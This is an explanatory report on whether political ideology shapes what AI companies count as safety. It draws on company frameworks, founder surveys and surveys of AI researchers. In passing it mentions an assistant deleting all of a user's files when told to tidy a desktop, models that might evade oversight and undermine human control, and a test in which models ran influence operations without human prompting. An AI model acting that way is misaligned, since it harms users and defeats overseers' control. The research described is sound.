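# Does political ideology shape what AI companies treat as safety?

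## What do AI companies mean by safety, and where could politics enter?

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from doing harm. The companies that build the most capable systems all say they do this work, and most of them publish long documents about it, but they disagree about which harms count. The work can cover people using a model for fraud or hacking, what a model will write about race or elections, and the possibility that a very capable system escapes human control. Politics may contribute to the disagreement, if a company's idea of danger follows from what its founders, executives or researchers believe about how to run a society.

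Five companies recur in the evidence. OpenAI, led by chief executive Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, led by its co-founder Demis Hassabis, is the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Meta, led by Mark Zuckerberg, owns Facebook and Instagram and also builds AI models; Alexandr Wang leads its AI work. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes Grok, in 2023. It now belongs to SpaceX, which Musk also runs.

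### The harms that companies file under safety

Misuse is harm that a person does deliberately with an AI system, so the rules often depend on signs of intent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how it wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should calculate it (4/3 × π, or about 4.2 cubic metres), but should refuse if the user adds that they are building the bomb and want to buy enough explosive.

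Content moderation, which predates chatbots, is the set of rules and systems a company uses to decide what speech or images its platform will carry or its model will produce. It focuses more on the content and its effect on the people who see it than on the motive of the person asking. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company now responds to requests for pictures of election interference with cartoons instead of realistic images. This makes people less likely to mistake an invented scene for a photograph, while still allowing satire.

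Political slant is a model's tendency to treat one political side more favourably than another. Unfair bias is the wider complaint that a model treats people worse because of their sex, race or membership of another group. To measure slant, Anthropic gives its models prompts that express views from across the political spectrum and compares the answers. A model scores badly if it defends one position at length and the opposing one in a single sentence. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% and 96% for two of the company's models.

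Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. It can be trivial, as in OpenAI's example of a user who types "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It can also be grave. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that understand their own situation, and can evade basic oversight, well enough that the company cannot rule out their undermining human control. Anthropic's use of the word "safe" centres on this concern. Fortune (2026) reported that in the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for Claude, being broadly safe means that humans can oversee the AI. OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes risk more broadly and includes plain mistakes, such as a wrong dose of medicine. The word "safe" may therefore mean quite different things in Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents.

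Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death, or of losing control over AI systems, from any cause involving AI. It overlaps with the other headings, since a terrorist with a model's help and a misaligned model acting alone could each kill a great many people. Companies address it mainly through frontier safety frameworks, published documents that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks can restrict development. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that in August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that a coming model might meet its Critical threshold for cyberattack. At that level, its framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

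Definitions of how large a harm must be before it counts vary a good deal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts as "severe harm" anything that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written to meet Californian and European law, uses a lower threshold of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks and gave them more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, as examples of catastrophe.

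Saeri and colleagues also found that some risks fit two categories. They have separate categories for people who use AI as a weapon and for dangerous capabilities, which might do damage through misuse, misalignment or accident. They acknowledge that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

### One persuasive model, several rulebooks

Suppose a company trains a model that writes election messages persuasive enough to change many votes. What kind of safety problem is that?

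Politics could enter as a form of misuse, which is mostly how OpenAI treats it. OpenAI's usage policies ban political campaigning in the same list as fraud, scams and spam. Under OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a candidate's aide may still use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to produce campaign emails at scale or tailor messages to segments of the electorate, even if a human reviews them before they go out. The rule depends on scale and automation, not on how persuasive the text is. OpenAI enforces it against users. Its investigations and security teams look for patterns of abuse, and the company restricts or closes the accounts responsible.

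Anthropic also treats election abuse as misuse, but defines it differently. It used to prohibit all campaign and lobbying content. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) dropped that ban but kept prohibitions on deception and voter targeting. Anthropic tests its models on elections with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, and it counts creating campaign content as legitimate. So an honest, untargeted mass email for a candidate seems to be acceptable to Anthropic but grounds for losing an account at the other company.

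When the issue is treated as one of speech, the concern is whether the same model writes as well for one party as for the other, and whether it nudges people who only wanted information. At OpenAI, the relevant rule is in the *Model Spec* rather than the usage policies, and it says ChatGPT should stay objective by default while the user keeps control. Different people are also involved. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a process in which anyone on OpenAI's staff can propose a change and people from research, product, legal, communications and other departments weigh in. The remedy is to retrain and re-test the model, and no user loses an account. Anthropic similarly rewards even-handed answers in training and adds instructions on neutrality to conversations on its own site.

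Or the company can ask how strong the persuasion is, whoever uses it and for whichever side. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contained a scale for exactly this:

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is |
|---|---|
| Low | About as persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | About as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper |
| High | As persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a country, with possibly dramatic effects on elections |
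| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

Under that framework, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could not develop a model further if it still scored Critical. A dedicated Preparedness team tested the models and reported to a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and, as Fortune (2025) reported, stopped assessing it before release. That September, Google DeepMind (2025) instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework, and the current version keeps it. A model crosses the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably result in harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model, the company must write a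 safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and have an internal body approve it. To study the capability, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned people either to a comparison without AI or to a model that steered them, explicitly or not, and recorded their attitudes before and after.

These classifications can lead to opposite judgments of the same model. A model that wrote highly effective propaganda equally well for every party would pass a test of political slant but could still be rated High on OpenAI's old scale. A company that treats the problem as a large-scale risk measures it before release and may never release the model, while a company that treats it as misuse releases the model and then acts against the people who abuse it.

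A company also doesn't have to choose once and for all. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists election interference and influence operations among its "systemic" risks, but argues that monitoring after release may deal with them better than testing before it. In a post about election rules, Anthropic reported a test of dangerous capability, which measured whether a model could run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. With the safeguards removed, two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half the tasks.

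There are decent arguments for and against counting manipulation as a severe risk. Google DeepMind does count it as a possible one, but argues against security measures that would hold back innovation, saying that the harm would unfold relatively slowly and that society has defences against it. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues, however, placed false information among the five most severe AI risks of the next five years. They also gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm over that period if companies and governments carry on as they are. That category includes weapons development and cyberattack as well as persuasion and political strategy, so the figure is weak evidence about elections in particular.

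### Where beliefs could come in

Facts about a model will not settle which safety rules apply to it. OpenAI more or less admits this in its post on the *Model Spec*, which describes deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" as "inherently value-laden". Politics could therefore influence the choice, though less than it may seem. Two people who vote the same way can still disagree about a persuasive model simply because one of them thinks political messages rarely change anybody's mind.

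Political ideology, a person's linked beliefs about how to run a society, also has several parts. The three that matter most here are views on regulation (how far government should control what businesses do), redistribution (how far it should tax richer people to support poorer ones) and speech (how far a state or a company should restrict what people may say). These views often go together, but not always, and they are relevant to different decisions. Views on speech might plausibly affect a ban on campaign emails, and views on regulation might affect whether an executive welcomes a law that requires testing. Views on redistribution have no obvious connection to either.

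A single left-right score hides how a person's views vary from issue to issue. Suppose a researcher scores each view from −1 for the usual left-wing answer to +1 for the usual right-wing one. A founder who wants high taxes on the rich (−1), wants government to leave companies alone (+1) and has no strong view on speech (0) averages zero. So does a founder with middling views on everything, yet the two would probably react differently to a proposed testing law. Views on speech are hard to place on a left-right scale even on their own, because some people on the left want companies to remove more speech to protect minorities, while others on the left distrust any company with that power. A single score is still useful, mainly because a good deal of political behaviour, such as giving money to one of two parties, is also a choice between two sides.

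Whose political beliefs matter depends on who makes the decision. In this report, "leaders" are founders and top executives, "researchers" do the technical work on AI, and "staff" are everyone the company employs, including lawyers and salespeople. These groups may differ in their politics, and they do differ in their power. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a handful of people at OpenAI decide: the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. The *Model Spec*, by contrast, has text from dozens of contributors. Evidence that most engineers at a company lean one way is therefore poor evidence about a decision its chief executive makes, and the chief executive's opinions may matter little to a rule that a large group drafted.

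Surveys and donation records can help show what people at AI companies believe, but not whether those beliefs change what the companies do. Even if the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic held very different views on political speech, those views might not be why the companies' campaign rules differ. OpenAI says its limits give the public and governments time to adapt, and before the 2024 elections it said it did not yet know how well personalised persuasion worked. Anthropic says it relaxed its ban because users reported that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Neither company mentions ideology in these explanations, but a company with an ideological reason would have little incentive to disclose it.

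Customers may also matter. Fortune noted that Claude is popular with businesses, while ChatGPT has a very large general audience, so a rule about campaign material might cost the two companies different amounts of money. Researchers call a factor like this a confounder because it influences both ideology and safety choices, or produces the same choices on its own. To show that beliefs made the difference, a researcher would want a case where beliefs changed, or differed between companies, while customers, the law and government pressure stayed roughly the same.

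## What do technology founders believe about regulation, redistribution and speech?

Most of the evidence on the politics of technology founders as a group comes from a single survey, which two political economists and a journalist ran in February 2017. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reported that founders were liberal (in the American sense, left of centre) on taxes, welfare, immigration and social issues, but conservative on regulation. The survey is still useful, mainly because the researchers measured regulation and redistribution on separate scales, but they did not ask about AI or free speech.

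### Who answered

The researchers drew a random sample of 8,499 people listed in 2013 as founders or chief executives on Crunchbase, a database of people in the technology industry. They tried out questions on small groups from this sample and used the answers to form their hypotheses. Then they registered their predictions and the questions that would test them, and emailed the final survey to 4,245 people who had not taken part in the trials. This made it harder for them to find a pattern in the answers and then claim to have expected it.

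Of the 4,245 founders, 691 (16%) replied. The researchers dropped 88 who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States, which left 603. Most were millionaires, and investors had put more than $19.6 billion into their companies. The sample included few founders whose companies had shut down, probably because their old email addresses no longer worked.

A response rate of 16% is respectable for this kind of survey but leaves room for bias. Liberal founders may have been more willing than conservative ones to answer academics' questions a month after Donald Trump's inauguration. The researchers re-weighted the answers to match the full list on traits such as company funding, and the results barely changed. They could not re-weight by political views, because Crunchbase doesn't record them. Donation records are consistent with the survey, though. For years before it, both technology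 employees and the industry's richest founders had given more to Democrats than to Republicans.

Broockman and colleagues asked two other groups the same questions in the same week. The first was 1,152 political donors, about 7% of the 16,400 they contacted. They deliberately included many from the top 1% of givers. The second was 1,636 members of the public, with quotas for education, sex, race and party. Only 4.4% of the public sample, about 70 people, said they were millionaires, so comparisons between founders and rich Americans in general are less reliable than the other comparisons.

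### Left on taxes, right on firing

The survey had four scales: regulation, redistribution, social issues and globalism (trade, immigration and concern for people abroad). For each scale, the researchers scored every answer from 0 (the most conservative option) to 1 (the most liberal) and averaged the scores, leaving out blanks and "don't know" answers.

The redistribution scale's five items cover universal health care even if it means higher taxes, programmes that benefit only the poorest Americans, higher taxes on incomes above $250,000, higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and federal spending on the poor.

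The paper lists seven items for regulation:

- whether ride services such as Uber should follow the same rules as taxis
- whether companies must treat "gig" workers, who take jobs one at a time, like regular workers
- whether it is too hard or too easy to fire people
- whether government regulation of business does more harm than good
- whether regulation of drones, of self-driving cars and of the way internet companies handle data should increase, stay the same or decrease (three separate items)

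Suppose a founder gives the conservative answer on Uber, gig work and firing (0 each) and somewhat disagrees that regulation does more harm than good (0.67). The founder also wants the same amount of regulation for drones (0.5), less for self-driving cars (0) and more for data (1). These seven answers add up to 2.17, which gives an average score of 0.31. Someone else could reach 0.31 with quite different answers, so even a score for a single area leaves out much of what a founder believes.

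These were the average scores:

| Group | Regulation | Redistribution | Social issues | Globalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Democratic donors | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Democrats in the public | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Republicans in the public | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Republican donors | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

On regulation, founders were more conservative than ordinary Republicans and close to Republican donors. On redistribution, they were level with ordinary Democrats and clearly to the right of Democratic donors. *The Rise of the ‘Liberaltarian’* (Gelfand, 2020) quotes Malhotra as saying that founders were more liberal on redistribution than traditional Democrats, but the scores don't support this.

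Among founders, 75.2% supported Clinton and 8.8% supported Trump. Most also supported universal health care even if it meant higher taxes (82%), and 83% gave some support to higher taxes on incomes above $1 million. But 82% said that it was too hard to fire workers, about 50 percentage points more than among Democratic donors. And 74% said that labour unions should have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors and 33% of Democratic voters.

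Few technology founders seem to want a minimal state, although commentators often call Silicon Valley libertarian. To test that label, the researchers asked people whether they would like to live in a society where government provides only defence and police and leaves everyone alone to earn what they can. Only 23.5% of founders agreed, compared with 68.4% of Republican donors and a surprising 43.8% of ordinary Democrats. The result is weaker evidence about milder forms of libertarianism, since a person can want far less government than America has and still reject a society without public schools.

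Respondents also answered a simpler question, which had them choose between four combinations of views. Most founders (60.1%) wanted to tax the wealthy to fund social programmes but not to regulate business tightly, compared with at most about 36% of any other group in the main surveys. Most Democratic donors (62.6%) wanted both the taxation and tight regulation, and most Republican donors (74.7%) wanted neither. Malhotra later called the founders' combination "liberal-tarianism". In the interview with Gelfand, he summed it up as letting markets operate and redistributing income afterwards.

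### Is it only self-interest?

Broockman and colleagues accept that self-interest is part of why founders oppose regulation, but they argue that founders also sincerely believe in markets and entrepreneurs. The distinction matters for AI safety because an executive who opposes a testing law on principle might oppose it even if it cost the company nothing, while one protecting profits might welcome a law that hurt competitors more.

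Founders were still more opposed to regulation than Democrats after the researchers adjusted for education, sex, age and income, and also when they compared people in the same zip code. These checks ruled out some simpler explanations, since founders are unusually rich, educated and male, and many live in California.

The survey also included an experiment on prices. Half the respondents, chosen at random, judged whether it was fair for Uber to charge more on a holiday, when many people want rides. The other half judged florists who charge more for flowers on a holiday. Among founders, 93% called Uber's increase fair and 96% called the florists' fair, which suggests they weren't merely defending their own industry. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in the public thought the florists' increase was unfair.

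I think the florists show that loyalty to the technology industry isn't the explanation, but not that self-interest is absent.

Founders are also business owners, and all owners benefit from being free to set their own prices. Republican donors approved of the florists almost as strongly (95%). Calling a price fair is also different from opposing a law.

A second experiment dealt with regulation directly. The researchers asked whether government regulation does more harm than good, but randomly varied what the question was about: business in general, the technology industry, the financial industry or the pharmaceutical industry. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), the averages were as follows:

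| Group | Business | Technology | Finance | Pharmaceuticals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 2.61 | 2.89 | 2.11 | 2.24 |
| Democratic donors | 1.67 | 2.13 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| Democrats in the public | 2.58 | 2.77 | 2.38 | 2.48 |

Founders objected more to regulation of technology than to regulation of business in general, but the difference was even larger among Democratic donors, most of whom have no stake in the industry. This supports the researchers' view that founders were not simply giving their own industry special treatment.

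The same numbers fit less well with the paper's broader conclusion that founders oppose regulation more than Democrats do in every industry. Founders did oppose it more than Democratic donors did. But ordinary Democrats opposed regulation of business about as much as founders did, and opposed regulation of banks and drug companies more. One possible reason is that members of the public agree more readily with survey statements of any kind, which would also explain why so many Democrats endorsed the minimal state.

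The researchers added a third test in response to a reviewer's comment, so it was not preregistered. They compared views on regulating three technology areas (drones, self-driving cars and internet data) with views on regulating finance, health insurance, and oil and gas. This time 0 meant that regulation should increase, 0.5 that it should stay the same and 1 that it should decrease. Founders scored 0.083 higher than the Democratic groups on the non-technology industries and about 0.095 higher on the technology ones. The two gaps are nearly the same, which again counts against the idea that founders are simply protecting their own industry.

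Adding up the paper's estimates puts the founders at about 0.35 on this scale for the three technology areas, which is on the side of more regulation. Their conservative average on the main scale must therefore depend a lot on questions such as those about firing and Uber. A founder who resents employment law may have little objection to rules for new and risky products, which AI safety laws more closely resemble.

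The researchers also looked for self-interest in founders' views on unions. Founders have more to lose from private-sector unions than from public-sector ones, yet the share who wanted unions to have less influence was similar for both, at 76% for private-sector unions and 72% for public-sector unions.

#### What the students thought

If belief in markets leads people into the technology industry, they should hold that belief before they join it. In March 2018 the researchers surveyed Stanford undergraduates, 158 in computer science and 76 in biology. About half of those invited in each group replied. Among the computer science students, 57% chose the combination of redistribution and light regulation, almost the same as the founders' 60%, compared with only 39% of the biology students.

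Computer science students agreed with founders that Uber and the florists could fairly raise their prices. But on the full regulation scale they averaged about 0.54, closer to the biologists (0.62) than to the founders (0.40). Like other Democrats, only about a quarter of the students wanted private-sector unions to have less influence, compared with three-quarters of founders. So a liking for market prices seems to come early, while hostility to unions may come later, perhaps from employing people or having money at stake.

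The researchers admit that students may already be thinking of their future interests, but reply that this would not explain why students who expect to become rich want to tax the rich. That is a fair point about taxes, though it doesn't settle the question for regulation. The study also compares two groups of students at only one time, so it can't show that any of them will keep their views.

Ferenstein also argued, in Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, that founders' views fit together because founders are radically optimistic about the future. In his account, they like whatever speeds up progress, including public money for research and education, and dislike whatever slows it down, including unions. He notes that 80% of founders would put economic growth ahead of economic equality. His explanation is plausible, and it would matter for AI if optimists also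 expected new technology to turn out well. But it rests largely on interviews with dozens of founders, and the survey's scales did not measure optimism.

### From ordinary founders to AI companies

These results are weak evidence about the people who run AI companies. The list of founders dates from 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded and eight years before Anthropic was. A typical respondent ran a far smaller business than either. Some of today's AI leaders had founded earlier companies and could have been on the list, but the published results are averages that don't identify individuals.

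The heads of AI companies may also be unusual among founders. Someone who starts a company because they fear AI could kill people has a reason to favour regulation that the founder of a delivery service lacks. Industry averages are a fairly poor starting point for guessing what such a person believes, and the person's own statements and donations are better evidence.

A smaller survey deals more directly with risky technology. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Entrepreneur Survey on Regulatory Threats to Emerging Technologies* (2017) presents results that Ferenstein and Garrett Johnson gathered from founders on Crunchbase. The sponsors were CALinnovates, which links technology companies with policymakers, and Lincoln Network, which promotes liberty through technology. The write-up gives no sample size, but it reports that 100% of respondents believed in the concept of charter schools,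 which suggests that the sample was small.

On self-driving cars, 73% of these founders wanted the government to err on the side of innovation rather than caution. They were more comfortable with rules that make companies disclose risks. For example, 72% wanted Congress to override a federal restriction on 23andMe, which sold genetic tests directly to customers, and 86% said customers should be able to see their results if the company had to explain how uncertain those results were. Support for independent contracting rose from about 65% to 80% if companies had to help workers understand the likely pay and risks.

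If founders think about AI in the same way, they would be more willing to accept a law that makes companies publish their safety tests than one that lets officials block a release. This is a guess, and it could be wrong because bystanders can't consent to the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic the way a customer can consent to the risk of a misleading genetic test. Some founders who prefer disclosure might therefore treat the two risks differently.

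### Have founders moved right since 2017?

Several of the industry's best-known figures have publicly moved towards the Republicans since the survey. FlowingData's *Political contributions from billionaires* (2025) describes a Washington Post analysis of donations by the 100 richest Americans, in which many of the technology billionaires backed Republicans in 2024. After a Trump fundraiser in San Francisco that year, the donor Jacob Helberg told The Hill that the campaign was creating "a generational realignment among technology founders".

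A year earlier, Malhotra (2023) had similarly conjectured in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* that technology elites were becoming more conservative on issues other than regulation. He pointed to their opposition to Covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates, their resistance to the new emphasis on racial equity after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, and their irritation with the left over free speech. Part of his explanation was that founders like to see themselves as rebels, and the left now dominated the culture. He acknowledged that he had no survey evidence for any of this.

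No survey of founders or investors from 2024 to 2026 appears to match the 2017 design, with a random sample from a known list, the same questions and comparison groups. The Star's *Silicon Valley backers want Harris to prioritize abortion rights, pro-tech policies* (2024) reported on the nearest equivalent, a poll of investors who had signed a pledge to support Kamala Harris. Respondents overwhelmingly rejected the idea that a few billionaires could speak for them, and Quartz reported that 96% felt aligned with Harris on social and economic issues. Because the poll included only investors who had pledged to support Harris, it is almost no help in estimating how many others had moved the other way.

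Other evidence suggests that the shift was narrower than the headlines implied. Riccardi (2025), in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right*, reported that some leaders had moved right while many ordinary technology workers had stayed liberal. Santa Clara County, which contains most of Silicon Valley, voted for Harris by 68% to 28%. It had swung 8 points towards Trump, but so had California as a whole. However, founders are a tiny share of the county's voters.

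An analysis in ProMarket used political donations to estimate the ideology of corporate directors and executives in general. Their long drift to the left had levelled off by 2024 but had not reversed. This is only weak evidence about technology founders, and the method might miss some people who changed sides. It gives each person a single "static" score based on their whole donation history, so a lifelong Democratic donor who switched in 2024 could still look like a Democrat.

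We also can't infer much about the average founder from the number of famous converts. If 50 of the 8,499 people on the researchers' list had switched parties, they would make up about 0.6% of it, too few for a survey of 600 to detect. But if those 50 included the heads of two or three leading AI companies, their switch could greatly affect those companies' decisions without noticeably changing the average.

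#### Changing parties without changing beliefs

A founder can also switch parties without changing opinions. The 60% who wanted redistribution without tight regulation agreed with Democrats on the first and Republicans on the second. They mostly backed Democrats in 2017, when they also shared the party's views on social issues and immigration. If a Democratic administration then became much tougher on technology companies, regulation might start to matter more to these founders than the issues on which they agreed with Democrats. Malhotra describes this kind of pressure, including the Biden administration's antitrust lawsuit against Google.

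McGillis (2026), in *How liberals lost tech*, accepts this account for Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, but not for Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook. He argues that Thiel has a sincere and much older hostility to established institutions, which made populism attractive to him in its own right, regardless of what Biden did.

The two accounts lead to different expectations about safety. An executive who switched parties over regulation might oppose a new AI law but leave the company's rules on harmful speech alone. One whose views on culture and institutions had changed might rewrite those rules too. Donations and endorsements aren't enough to tell the two cases apart, since both executives would support the same candidate. Asking the same founders the 2017 questions again would help tell them apart, at least on regulation and redistribution.

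### Speech is the largest gap

The 2017 survey had no questions about speech. The closest were questions about raising children, such as whether independence matters more than respect for elders, which researchers use to measure authoritarianism. Founders scored very low on authoritarianism. People who dislike conformity may well be more tolerant of offensive opinions, but the researchers used the measure to explain views on issues such as abortion and gay marriage, not on speech.

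In the Foundation for American Innovation survey, 92% of founders said that people should have access to end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages secret from governments and even from the company that carries them. This shows strong resistance to government surveillance of private messages, but not what founders think a company should do about public ones. A founder who opposes every government order to remove a post could still want the company to remove racist abuse, or to leave up anything legal.

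Polls of the public can't show what most founders believe. In a survey of 2,020 registered voters published by TechNet (2025), an industry group, 51% said that the American technology industry was friendlier to free speech than it had been five years before, as did 59% of Republicans. Voters may have been reacting to changes in what platforms allowed, or to news about a few owners.

Even a good survey question about social media might not show what founders want from a chatbot. A person who thinks a platform should carry a user's racist joke might not want the company's own chatbot to write one, because then the company's product produces the words. Researchers would have to ask founders about both to learn whether their views on speech could explain a chatbot's rules.

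## What are the politics of AI researchers, and do they predict views on AI risk?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys place themselves on the political left, though usually not far from the centre. There is much less evidence on whether their politics affect how they see the dangers of AI. The available evidence points to a weak link, but most of it comes from questions that are not closely related to what companies treat as safety.

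### Left of centre, but seldom far left

The most useful figures come from a survey on another subject. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, wanted to know whether people expect AI systems ever to have experiences, such as seeing or feeling pain, from their own point of view. They also asked people to place themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). In May 2024, 459 researchers and 742 members of the American public did so:

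| Position on the scale | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 13.1% | 19.7% |
| 2–4 | 56.4% | 24.7% |
| 5 (midpoint) | 14.4% | 18.3% |
| 6–7 | 13.5% | 18.3% |
| 8–10 | 2.6% | 19.0% |

Of the 459 researchers, 319 (69.5%) placed themselves left of the midpoint, 66 (14.4%) on it and 74 (16.1%) right of it. In the public sample, about 44% were on the left and 37% on the right. Researchers were less likely than the public to choose the two positions furthest left. The main differences were that researchers clustered on the moderate left and almost none (12) were on the firm right.

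The researchers were randomly selected from people who published in 2022 at leading machine learning conferences or in one leading journal. Of the 9,407 who received an invitation, 582 (6.2%) took part. The invitation said only that the survey was about AI and offered $50, so people with strong views on machine consciousness had no special reason to reply. As with the founder survey, though, nobody knows the politics of those who didn't answer, who were 94% of those invited.

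At least 43 researchers finished the survey but skipped the question about politics. Even if all of them were right of the midpoint, the share on the right would rise only from 16% to 23%.

These people also don't represent the staff of AI companies well. About 78% worked in universities, many of them as PhD students, and only 94 people (17.5%) worked in industry. The published totals for political orientation combine the two groups. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that a future study should focus on researchers who build the most capable systems.

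Of the researchers, 45% lived in North America and a third lived in Europe. About half of the sample came from Asia originally. The comparison with the American public is only rough, because someone who supports public health insurance might feel centrist in Germany and left-wing in Texas. A single scale could also obscure mixed views like those of the technology founders, who mostly backed Democrats but disliked regulation.

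### The people who work on alignment

Alignment researchers try to prevent misalignment, so their politics are especially relevant to how companies think about that risk. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on a survey of about 125 of them by AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research. About 55% of respondents called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four called themselves conservative. The others held various views, and many wrote in their own labels.

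The 55% and 69.5% figures come from surveys that asked different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that alignment researchers are less left-wing than other AI researchers. Someone who chooses 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 is left of the midpoint but might not want to be called a progressive.

AE Studio recruited nearly all its survey respondents by posting on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the dangers of advanced AI, and promised to give $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent. Both choices favour people who belong to that community and think its organisations do good. A company safety engineer who never reads the forum would probably not have seen the survey, and one who thought the organisations useless would have had little reason to fill it in.

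The sample included at least one person each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% of respondents said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The survey is decent evidence about the community around LessWrong, but much weaker evidence about the safety teams of large companies, which also employ people who came from cybersecurity or content moderation.

Berg and colleagues also measured three moral values. Respondents cared little about tradition and a lot about compassion, but they varied widely in how much they valued liberty, which is plausibly the value most relevant to regulation. Two alignment researchers might both call themselves progressive and still disagree about whether a government should be able to stop a company from training a model.

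About two-thirds of respondents supported pausing or slowing AI development. An obvious next step is to check whether those who valued liberty most were less supportive of a pause. Berg and colleagues suspect that the field has neglected how liberty bears on alignment. They also released a tool for exploring the answers.

They also worry that a field with almost no conservatives could develop the problems that critics see in universities, particularly as safety researchers do more policy advocacy. That concern seems reasonable, since a group that wants Congress to pass a law would benefit from members who can tell when an argument will put off half of its audience. But the survey does not show that the shortage of conservatives has changed anyone's judgment about what is dangerous.

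### Does politics predict what researchers think?

Dreksler and colleagues tested this with regressions, which estimate how answers change with one trait while holding the others constant. The traits were political orientation, age, gender, religiosity and how often a person used generative AI.

Researchers further to the right were more likely to agree that society should protect the welfare of businesses for their own sake. The same was true of the public, but the effect was markedly larger among researchers. In both groups, people further to the right were less supportive of protecting the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience. Right-leaning researchers were also slightly less likely to think such systems should have legal protection from mistreatment, or the kind of care people give pets.

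The result about businesses is unsurprising, since many people consider sympathy for business part of being on the right, but it does suggest that the scale measured something real. The result about AI welfare is more interesting, but it is weak evidence about views on risk. One person might oppose protecting AI systems because they could threaten humanity, and another because they find the idea of a suffering computer silly. Those two people would probably disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

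These regressions were all exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. At the usual 5% threshold, a hundred tests would produce about five "significant" results even if there were no real links. A pattern across several items, like the one for AI welfare, is therefore more trustworthy than a weak association with one.

The survey's questions on regulation are more relevant to company safety. In the American public, people further to the right were less likely to want governments to regulate now for AI with subjective experience, and more likely to want them never to do so. Dreksler and colleagues describe no similar pattern among researchers, but they describe only some of their significant results, and only about 260 researchers saw each of these questions.

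A comparison of the two groups is more revealing:

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Researchers who agreed | Public who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should pass regulation now | 41% | 66% |
| Governments should ban it | 15% | 31% |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 68% | 85% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience | 46% | 59% |

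The researchers were much less keen on regulating AI than the public, even though far more of them were on the left. Almost as many opposed regulation now (40%) as supported it. Being on the left is therefore not enough to make people worry about AI and want rules for it, and something else must outweigh whatever politics contributes. It could be technical knowledge, a professional interest in avoiding regulation, or the fact that many of the researchers lived outside America. Left-leaning researchers might still support regulation more than their right-leaning colleagues do, because a comparison of averages can't rule that out.

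### A much larger study of the public

The clearest evidence that ideology matters little comes from people who don't work on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how strongly people agreed, from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. They sorted people into left, centre and right using three questions, on income equality, public or private ownership, and government responsibility.

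Once they had adjusted for other traits, they found these differences in support:

| Comparison | Difference on the 7-point scale |
|---|---|
| Left rather than centre | +0.09 |
| Right rather than centre | −0.04 |
| High rather than low knowledge of AI | +0.26 |
| Aged 65 or over rather than 18–34 | +0.60 |
| Sees AI as a risk rather than an opportunity | +0.63 |

Neither difference by ideology was statistically significant. The gap between left and right was about 0.13 points, roughly a fifth of the gap between people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity.

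This analysis holds perceived risk constant, so it compares left-wing and right-wing people who are equally worried about AI. If ideology works mainly by making some people more worried than others, this adjustment would remove most of the effect we want to find.

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment is less open to this objection. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. Aiming for safety made a proposal about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen.

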